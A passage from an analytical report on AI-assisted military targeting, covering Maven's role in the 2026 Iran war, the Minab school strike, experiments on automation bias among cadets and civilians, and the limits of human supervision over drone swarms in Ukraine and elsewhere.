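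Designers can interrupt the loop by requiring a person to identify the target again, using images taken after the last strike, before the software may propose another strike.

### Settings chosen in advance

Someone chooses a system's settings before any particular attack, and each choice affects every target the software handles. The confidence threshold in rescue software works the same way. Suppose a rescue service carries out 200 searches a year, each for one walker on a hillside with 400 warm rocks. At a low threshold, the software flags 95% of the walkers and 2% of the rocks, so it misses 10 walkers a year and teams visit 1,600 rocks. At a higher threshold, it flags 80% of the walkers and 0.5% of the rocks, so it misses 40 walkers and teams visit 400 rocks. Whoever raises the threshold causes 30 more misses a year without deciding to ignore any particular walker.

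Raising the detection threshold keeps more civilian vehicles off the list of nominated targets but also leaves out more launchers. If the software uses the same threshold to detect civilians near a target, raising it also means fewer warnings about them.

Ranking weights have a similar effect. Suppose the rescue software scores each sighting as follows:

score = w × likelihood + (1 − w) × urgency

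Likelihood is the chance that the sighting is the walker, urgency is a rating from 0 to 1 of the danger there, and w is the weight someone chose for likelihood.

| Sighting | Likelihood | Urgency | Score if w = 0.7 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape on a path | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Shape by a river | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The team goes to the path first if w is above 0.6 and to the river first if it is below. Similarly, targeting software that weights time to strike heavily will tend to recommend the nearest weapon, even if one further away would do less damage to the surroundings.

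A factor left out of the scoring formula has no effect on a target's rank. For example, if the formula ignores the age of a target's record, a building last checked ten years ago can rank as high as one checked yesterday. Designers also choose whether an outdated record blocks a nomination or only triggers a warning, which users are most likely to dismiss when they are in a hurry.

### The Maven Smart System

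The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes the recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their results alongside other data. According to CSIS, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using the platform to draw on 179 data sources in 2024.

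Maven replaced separate terminals, and sometimes printouts, with one map. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts had previously spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000 people. This comparison shows the labour saved but doesn't measure how often the targets are correct. Public accuracy figures are old, and the models may have improved a great deal since. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven's recognition was about 60% correct, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as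 bad weather. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven's introduction, though the timing alone doesn't show that Maven caused the increase.

With large language models, users can now question the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work in Maven. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products.

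On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. This status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco said it also signals to the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance, and that formal training was still missing (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September.

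A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the new status could, in theory, turn Maven from a tool that proposes targets for human review into one that commands attacks. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS questions whether Maven suits a larger role. Maven provides a common intelligence picture, which shows what is where and supports targeting. CSIS contrasts this with a common operational picture, in which software plans missions, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and directs thousands of drones in real time. Ukraine's Delta comes closer to that. The two overlap somewhat, since Palantir lists "battlespace management" among Maven's functions, but choosing an aircraft for one strike is a much smaller problem than continually assigning tasks and airspace to 1,000 drones.

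### Systems that do not exchange data

Maven also has to work with software that the armed services are developing separately. The Navy has Project Overmatch and the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System. The Army has Next Generation Command and Control, for which Lockheed Martin and Anduril lead separate teams. Drone makers also have their own control programs, such as Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND. CSIS says each of these programs solves the coordination problem only for its maker's drones.

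To connect ten systems directly to one another, engineers have to build and maintain 45 connections. With a common format, each system needs only one converter, or ten in total. Until two systems are connected, someone has to copy each target from one screen to the other, so the process can't be fully automatic, however good the software is on either side. A person copying by hand might notice a mistake but might also type the wrong coordinates.

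A connection can also lose information. Suppose one system stores a target's position, label, age and degree of certainty, but the system receiving the data has fields only for position and label. The second system can't filter out old or doubtful reports. Security rules create further barriers. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said that the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres and that secure computing power is one of its biggest challenges.

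In May 2026 the Army brought contractors together at Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak, an effort to connect their systems through open interfaces. CSIS calls the effort a step in the right direction but only a patch. CSIS wants government-owned software that accepts any manufacturer's drones, so that an Army drone could direct a Navy weapon that was closer to the target. Making Maven the single command platform would also reduce the number of connections, but the former official who spoke to DefenseScoop warned that this would tie the Pentagon to Palantir for a decade.

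### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

Maven's largest known use is in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's total was 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds.

Accounts differ on what Maven and Claude did in the war on Iran. Officials said Maven identified high-priority targets and helped to choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Ukrainian site Hvylya relayed a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them and evaluated the strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of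 interest. At least some targets came from lists prepared before the war, which US Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked about in a letter to the defense secretary. The share of targets that software nominated therefore remains unknown.

Much of what is known about errors concerns the school in Minab, which was hit on the first day. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Associated Press (2026) reported that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper told the Senate in May that an American bomb may have destroyed the school. He said it was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. According to the Miami Herald, investigations by human rights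 groups and news organisations contradict that claim. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

Explanations of the cause come mostly from unnamed officials and remain allegations. The fullest is CNN's, relayed in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*. The school once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard facility, but satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The military's record of the facility was more than ten years old. Before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update and did not get to this one because they prioritized moving targets and immediate threats. The database displayed a warning that the information needed checking. According to CNN's sources, senior officers, who had to approve any target added to the strike list, bypassed such warnings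 to save time.

According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The summary also reports that Pentagon investigators found some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, and that officials said some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

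If these accounts are correct, the attack followed from an old record, a preset order of priorities and a warning that users could override, none of which requires AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed people. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, including one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). But staff who expected Maven to catch stale data may have checked less carefully themselves. In that case the software contributed to the error even if it worked as designed.

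The strike also shows how an error can persist after an attack. American damage assessment has three stages. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two within a week, establishing what the strike had hit and damaged. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out the third, a full review of the relevant intelligence, after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the agencies involved in the strike should not examine it.

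A photo caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* alleges that the school was attacked twice, 40 minutes apart. If that is true, an assessment between the attacks might have prevented the second. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Without such a rule, staff can go on using the same records and settings before they know what went wrong.

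### When speed is worth the risk

The military case for speed is strongest when a target is moving or about to fire. If the rocket launcher stays in the open for ten minutes, a process that takes an hour will let it escape and perhaps fire on the town again. Cooper said AI had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan says intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now takes two or three seconds. Faster warnings carry little risk, because a false one usually causes no more than a detour.

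The case is weaker for a building that has been in a database for ten years. A force may need to hit many buildings at once to achieve surprise, but staff can check them in the weeks before the attack. If comparing a record with a recent image took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Real checks may take much longer, and CNN's sources described analysts who ran out of time. Commanders could still have attacked fewer targets on the first day.

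A longer wait between nomination and strike also gives corrections more time to arrive. Suppose the correction to a mistaken record takes two days on average to reach the target list, with the same chance of arriving in each hour until it does. The correction then has a 78% chance of arriving before a strike three days after the nomination, but only a 2% chance of arriving before a strike one hour after it. Waiting helps only if the correction can reach the list at all, and in the case of Minab, the analyst's note had reportedly existed for more than six years.

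Speed also helps less further down a ranked list. If the ranking is sound, later targets offer less military advantage, but their records are just as likely to be wrong. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

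Designers can set different speeds for different targets. Software could quickly submit a launcher under continuous observation for approval, but block a fixed site until someone has compared its record with a recent image. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent such harm in their AI tools, "so they don't get them".

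## What a human approver can check

A rule that someone must check a target before it can be attacked is useful only to the extent that the check can catch mistakes. An officer who presses a button has formally approved the target, even if nothing on the screen could have revealed a mistake.

### What a meaningful approval needs

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes the scholar Elke Schwarz on what people need to supervise such systems properly. They should have adequate information about the target, the system and the context, as well as training, a system that testers have found reliable, and a chance to step in before it is too late. In practice, an officer approving attacks needs relevant information, enough time, an alternative and the power to refuse.

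Suppose an officer has to decide whether to approve a strike on a rocket launcher in a barn, next to a farmhouse that has become a clinic. A confidence score of 0.97 for "rocket launcher" doesn't measure the risk to the clinic. The officer needs to know when someone last checked the surrounding buildings, where the report of the launcher came from and whether the sightings behind it are independent. The officer also needs enough time to act on a doubt, for example by sending another drone to look.

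In ordinary over-reliance, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a commander sees several plausible targets, gives the software's recommendation too much weight and picks the wrong one. Software can also narrow the options before the commander sees them. If a launcher is in a barn near a clinic and the software lists three bombs for the strike, the officer may compare them carefully and never consider waiting until the launcher drives away from the clinic.

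An approver's power to refuse a strike depends mostly on the organisation. If officers have to justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, or if superiors count strikes per shift, refusing is harder than approving. War on the Rocks describes this as an institutional problem that better software won't fix.

### Eighty nominations an hour

Suppose software nominates 80 targets an hour and a proper review takes three minutes. That is 240 minutes of work every hour, which would occupy four reviewers without breaks. Keeping four seats filled day and night takes 17 people working 40 hours a week. Two reviewers could keep up only by spending 90 seconds on each target. If they took three minutes, they would clear 40 targets an hour and the backlog would grow by 40 an hour.

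Halving the time for a review can force the reviewer to skip whole steps. Suppose a three-minute review consists of 40 seconds to read the record and its date, 50 to compare it with a recent image, 30 to look at nearby sites and 60 to call the unit that reported the target. A reviewer with 90 seconds can finish only the reading and the image comparison. Losing the call probably does the most harm, because no other step could bring in information the system doesn't already have.

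Even four reviewers would fall behind in practice, because nominations arrive in bursts and some cases take longer than others. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and widely varying review times), their queue would keep growing, but a fifth reviewer would cut the average wait to under two minutes.

Short reviews need little staff time compared with the rest of a large campaign. At the average American rate in Iran of about 340 targets a day, reviewing each target for three minutes would take 17 hours of work, or little more than two people's shifts. A force that can carry out thousands of strikes can provide those staff, so a review lasting a few seconds would reflect a choice about staffing or pace.

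Extra time helps only if reviewers stay alert. If 1% of nominations are wrong, each of the four reviewers sees one bad case about every five hours, after approving 99 good ones.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation, such as one to strike a wreck, or to miss a problem that the software didn't flag, as when an officer assumes no clinic is nearby because the no-strike list is empty. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is accurate enough to rely on.

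*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make users worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

The broadest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively,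 and others that testing was still under way.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those moderately familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is sensible when the advice is correct, so the switching rate alone doesn't measure how often people trusted the software too much.

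Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the damage from bad advice more directly. They showed 135 people a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then asked which symbol had accompanied one of the images. A humanoid robot, which had described itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their initial answers were 72.1% correct, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

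These participants took the task seriously. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. But the participants had little besides a fading memory to base their answers on. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed theirs.

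### Experiments with military participants

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had heard that the adviser was well tested, while civilians changed theirs about as often with either description.

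The comparison is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of military training. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, although their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for such differences. The design also couldn't detect one form of automation bias, overlooking a danger because the software gave no warning.

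Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That rejection rate is doubtful. They say the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in these trials, but the 1,592 civilian trials are close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%). The "rejections" therefore probably include many cases where someone had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

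*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching a soldier and decided whether to shoot. The films carried a correct on-screen label, a wrong one or none. Among the first 54 cadets, neither correct nor wrong labels made a significant difference. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred the films for another 27 cadets, and again found no significant effect. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

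The cadets still made serious mistakes. In the clear films, their estimated chance of responding correctly was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when that person held an oddly shaped camera. This suggests that an accurate on-screen label is a weak safeguard if people are confident in what they think they see.

The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. More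 detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

That experiment is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Explanations that make people approve more strikes are an improvement only if the additional approvals are correct. Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, and they don't have a commander waiting for the next target.

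The experiments suggest that people rely on software most when they can't judge for themselves. The Australian cadets watched the person they might shoot and ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants had only a vague memory and followed a robot's random advice. An officer approving a database record may be as well trained as the cadets but, without a recent image, has no more direct evidence than Holbrook's participants.

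### The Patriot deaths and the dispute over Lavender

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They say an error in an automated aid led to further human and machine failures, in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automatic settings.

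People were operating the batteries, but an operator who judges a track only from the system's own display adds no independent evidence. Their agreement therefore does little to confirm the track. To catch an error by the system, the operator would need information from outside it, such as a flight plan or a call to the air controllers, and enough time to use that information.

Lavender, an Israeli system, is harder to assess because the basic facts are in dispute. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, puts the number marked at more than 37,000 in the early weeks of the war and refers to reports that many operators approved a target in as little as 20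 seconds.

The Israeli military disputed several parts of the reporting. According to Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that human analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. It said its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

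Reviewing 37,000 targets at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 1,850 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for ten people. If the reports of 20-second approvals are accurate, the number of targets alone doesn't explain the speed. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

Longer reviews would also have made little difference if the limits on civilian harm were loose, because an analyst applying a limit set by superiors could study a target for an hour and still approve an attack that a stricter limit would rule out. NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, as saying that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, says that in the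 Gaza war the military accepted about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level member of Hamas. The military says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict.

Kahn and colleagues separate automation bias from bad procedures. If orders tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and training individual reviewers won't correct it. Under such orders, soldiers who are sceptical of AI in an experiment might still approve its recommendations quickly on duty.

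Shereshevsky is also concerned that targeting software could increase the total destruction even if every approval were correct. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while software could find 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and limited capacity to find targets used to restrain armies. A person who reviews targets one by one doesn't have to decide whether the total is too high. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter limits for software-assisted strikes, such as allowing civilian harm only for high-value targets. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky says it is unclear whether armies without such software would cause much less destruction.

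### When human review makes things worse

People can also overrule software that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

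Whether review helps depends on how well reviewers can tell valid nominations from wrong ones. Suppose 72 of the 80 nominations in an hour are valid and eight are wrong. If reviewers reject six of the wrong ones and seven of the valid ones, 67 targets remain, and the valid share rises from 90% to 97%. If they instead reject a quarter of each kind, 54 valid targets and six wrong ones remain, and the valid share is still 90%. This prevents two wrong strikes, the same number that cancelling 20 nominations at random would prevent on average.

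As software improves, the same reviewers reject more valid targets for each mistake they catch. If only one nomination in 80 were wrong, they would reject about 11 valid targets for each mistake caught. That may still be worthwhile, because the military may find a rejected target again but can't undo the killing of a family. The comparison also assumes that reviewers and software do the same task. Recognition software may identify trucks better than an officer can, but perhaps only the officer would consider whether a truck is carrying wounded people.

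The harm from a reviewer's mistake depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. An officer who can only veto nominated targets may let an enemy escape, but can't add a wrong target. The Vincennes crew could override a civilian identification, so their mistake killed people. Designers could therefore let any reviewer stop an attack, but require independent evidence before anyone overrides a warning that an object is civilian.

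Delay is also a problem, though much of it comes from understaffing. If the rocket launcher will be exposed for ten minutes, five reviewers with an average wait of less than two minutes can usually finish a three-minute review in time. With two reviewers, a nomination that arrives after an hour joins a queue of 40 and waits another hour. Staff could move urgent cases to the front, but fixed sites would then wait longer. In defence against incoming missiles, the whole engagement may last less than a minute, and even one reviewer may be too slow. People then have to make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose the system's settings and decide when to switch it on.

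### One person and 100 robots

The person who approves attacks may also have to supervise the swarm. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The paper studies the final field exercise of OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, one "swarm commander" at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed a mix of small aircraft and ground vehicles through a mock town to gather information and secure a target.

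The commander assigned tasks rather than steering each robot. Before the mission, planners had prepared sets of tasks that the commander could start with a single signal. During the mission, the commander could give a task to a particular vehicle or a named group, or choose a building to search and let a central program pick suitable vehicles nearby. Aircraft could also swap places automatically when their batteries ran low.

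Wearable sensors recorded measures such as heart rate and posture, and software used them to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. The software classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues say workload often crossed the threshold, but the commanders still completed their missions. RUSI says one person can now control 100 drones, far above the limit of five that researchers predicted in 2007.

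The result depended on favourable conditions. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The targets, civilians and hazards were mostly printed tags that the robots read and looked up in a table, so nobody had to tell soldiers from civilians in unclear images. Other people changed the batteries and walked through the launch area with a device that revived "neutralised" aircraft. In The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Julie Adams called the work a first step towards the data needed for such systems, not a final solution.

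In Ukraine, by contrast, CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera. The team includes the pilot, someone watching sensors and signs of electronic warfare, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. 100 separate strikes would therefore need 300 to 600 people if no one worked on more than one. This is far more than OFFSET's one person for 100 robots, partly because the OFFSET figure leaves out support staff. The automation in OFFSET also mostly replaced piloting and coordination, not the decision to attack.

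A person who divides their attention equally among 100 drones has 36 seconds an hour for each. That may be enough when the drones are searching empty hillsides. But if each drone found one possible target an hour, and each target took three minutes to review, the 100 reviews would keep five people busy full-time. The number of drones one person can direct is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks that person can properly approve.

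### Approving a target, a group or an area

An officer can make fewer decisions by approving more with each one. The officer might approve an attack on one launcher, on a battery of four launchers in an orchard, or on any rocket launcher that drones find in a particular part of the valley during the next 30 minutes.

| What the officer approves | What the officer can check | What the drones must get right |
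|---|---|---|
| One target | That object, its surroundings and recent images | Finding the same object again |
| A group of targets | Each known member and the space between them | Telling members from other vehicles nearby |
| An area with a time limit | Usual traffic, known civilian sites and the software's error rate | What each object is, and who is near it |

When the officer approves an area, they may be approving attacks on objects nobody has seen yet. If 60 civilian trucks an hour use the valley road and the software mistakes 0.5% of them for rocket launchers, the chance of at least one mistake is about 14% over 30 minutes (30 trucks) and 70% over four hours (240 trucks). Shortening the time limit or choosing an area without the road would reduce the risk without changing the software. This is one reason, as Lushenko notes, the idea of "meaningful human control" is tied to limits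 in time and space.

Group approvals also depend on how the drones combine their decisions. Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes groups in which each drone must meet its own targeting threshold, groups that succeed if enough members reach their targets, and groups that follow a lead drone. The officer can examine each target if each requires a separate confirmation, but when the drones follow a leader, one approval may commit them all, and a mistake by the leader spreads to the rest. Engineers and commanders choose the arrangement before the drones take off. If it doesn't require a human decision on a target, no one can point to such a decision later, which complicates legal responsibility.

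A time-limited approval also ends without a stop order, which might not reach drones that have lost contact. To keep a 30-minute approval in force for four hours, an officer would have to grant it eight times, which takes 24 minutes at three minutes each. Renewing it without looking would leave the 70% risk unchanged. But if families fleeing the fighting start using the road in the second hour, a new image at the next renewal gives the officer a chance to notice them and refuse.

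## What trials and combat use have shown

Armed forces have tried several of these arrangements, from one pilot for each drone to letting a drone select a target within an area. The accounts vary a lot in quality, so it helps to ask of each case how many drones took part, what they coordinated among themselves, what a person decided, what the conditions were and who is reporting. The source matters because several of the best-known cases depend on a manufacturer's press release or one person's word.

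### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airbases across several Russian time zones with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled close to the bases in wooden containers. Oktenli writes for the Lieber Institute that each drone reportedly had its own pilot, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said there were as many operators as drones. So people coordinated the attack, and neither account describes the drones exchanging information or dividing the targets among themselves.

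RUSI calls the drones "partially autonomous" and the attack "swarm-like" because it relied on autopilots and machine vision. Each drone could still have had its own pilot. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a pre-planned route. A drone can do that without tracking the other 116.

Accounts of the damage also differ. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the attack destroyed dozens of warplanes. Soon after the attack, American officials told Reuters that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. The operation is better evidence of what 117 pilots can do with good planning and surprise than of what drone swarms can do, although the British article uses it to introduce a swarm experiment.

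### Swarmer's groups of three

The best-documented case of drones dividing work in combat involves software from the company Swarmer. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes Ukrainian units that had been using the software for most of a year. One officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times.

A typical group has three drones: one for reconnaissance and two bombers, which may each carry up to 25 small bombs. A person sets the zone in which the drones look for enemy positions, picks targets from the reconnaissance drone's video and orders the attack. The drones then calculate which bomber goes first and when, based on their distance from the target, remaining battery power and munitions. They also adjust to each other's movements to avoid collisions.

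The usual group of three drones needs an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, the same ratio as in Spider's Web, although bombers that can attack repeatedly may still achieve more per person. The saving would be larger if the same crew could manage 25 drones, the most that Swarmer had successfully tested, because each person would then account for about eight. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones.

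Two features limit the operator's control. To reduce the risk of interference, the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute. An order to abort may therefore have to wait for the next transmission, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute. Software also assesses the damage after each bomb, and the drones keep attacking until it identifies the target as destroyed. If it mistook a wreck for a working vehicle, the bombing could continue under the original approval.

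The officer's account is stronger evidence than a company's because he has used the software in combat. But it doesn't include how often the bombs hit, how often the crew aborted or whether anyone checked for civilian harm.

### The V2U and the report from Chasiv Yar

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself using AI, and that Russian forces were using it around Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian specialists reported that V2Us flew in small groups with differently coloured wings, and inferred that the drones recognised one another by sight. That would let them keep some coordination when jamming blocked their radios.

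Most of this evidence comes from wreckage and watching the drones in flight. A recovered computer can show that a drone was able to recognise vehicles, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Russian crew decided before launch, such as whether they chose a particular target or only an area. The coloured wings could also have a more ordinary purpose, such as helping people on the ground tell the aircraft apart. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons, but it also needs an accurate description to defend against them. The drones were at least observed in a real war, under conditions most trials cannot reproduce.

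Oktenli writes that RUSI analysts have often described the groups of drones in Russia's much larger long-range attacks as following a lead element. RUSI also cites evidence that, without good planning software, Russia gets less out of each drone when it sends hundreds at once than when it sends fewer. Launching many drones together therefore doesn't make them a swarm, and may even waste some of them.

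The most serious claim about autonomy concerns a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024 at Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report of the test published in June 2026. According to that report, ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no person taking part in the final decision to attack.

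The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it and officially maintains that it doesn't field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Even if the government wanted to confirm the claim, doing so would be difficult because, as Small Wars Journal points out, drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Somebody must have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a separate drone watching the area. If so, that drone's footage would be the evidence to ask for.

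Even if the account is accurate, it does not establish whether the ten drones shared what they found, as a swarm in the strict sense would, or each searched alone. It is also unknown how many objects the drones assessed but did not attack. Several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, so the ability to tell them from soldiers mattered in practice.

Small Wars Journal adds that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is doubtful, because a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel didn't say whether the Kargu-2 had killed anyone or prove that it was operating autonomously at the time. Public evidence therefore doesn't establish in either case that the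 weapons attacked people autonomously.

### Three targets in Florida

The people who run trials often publish little more than the result, even though they control the conditions and can record everything, which should make trials easier to assess than combat.

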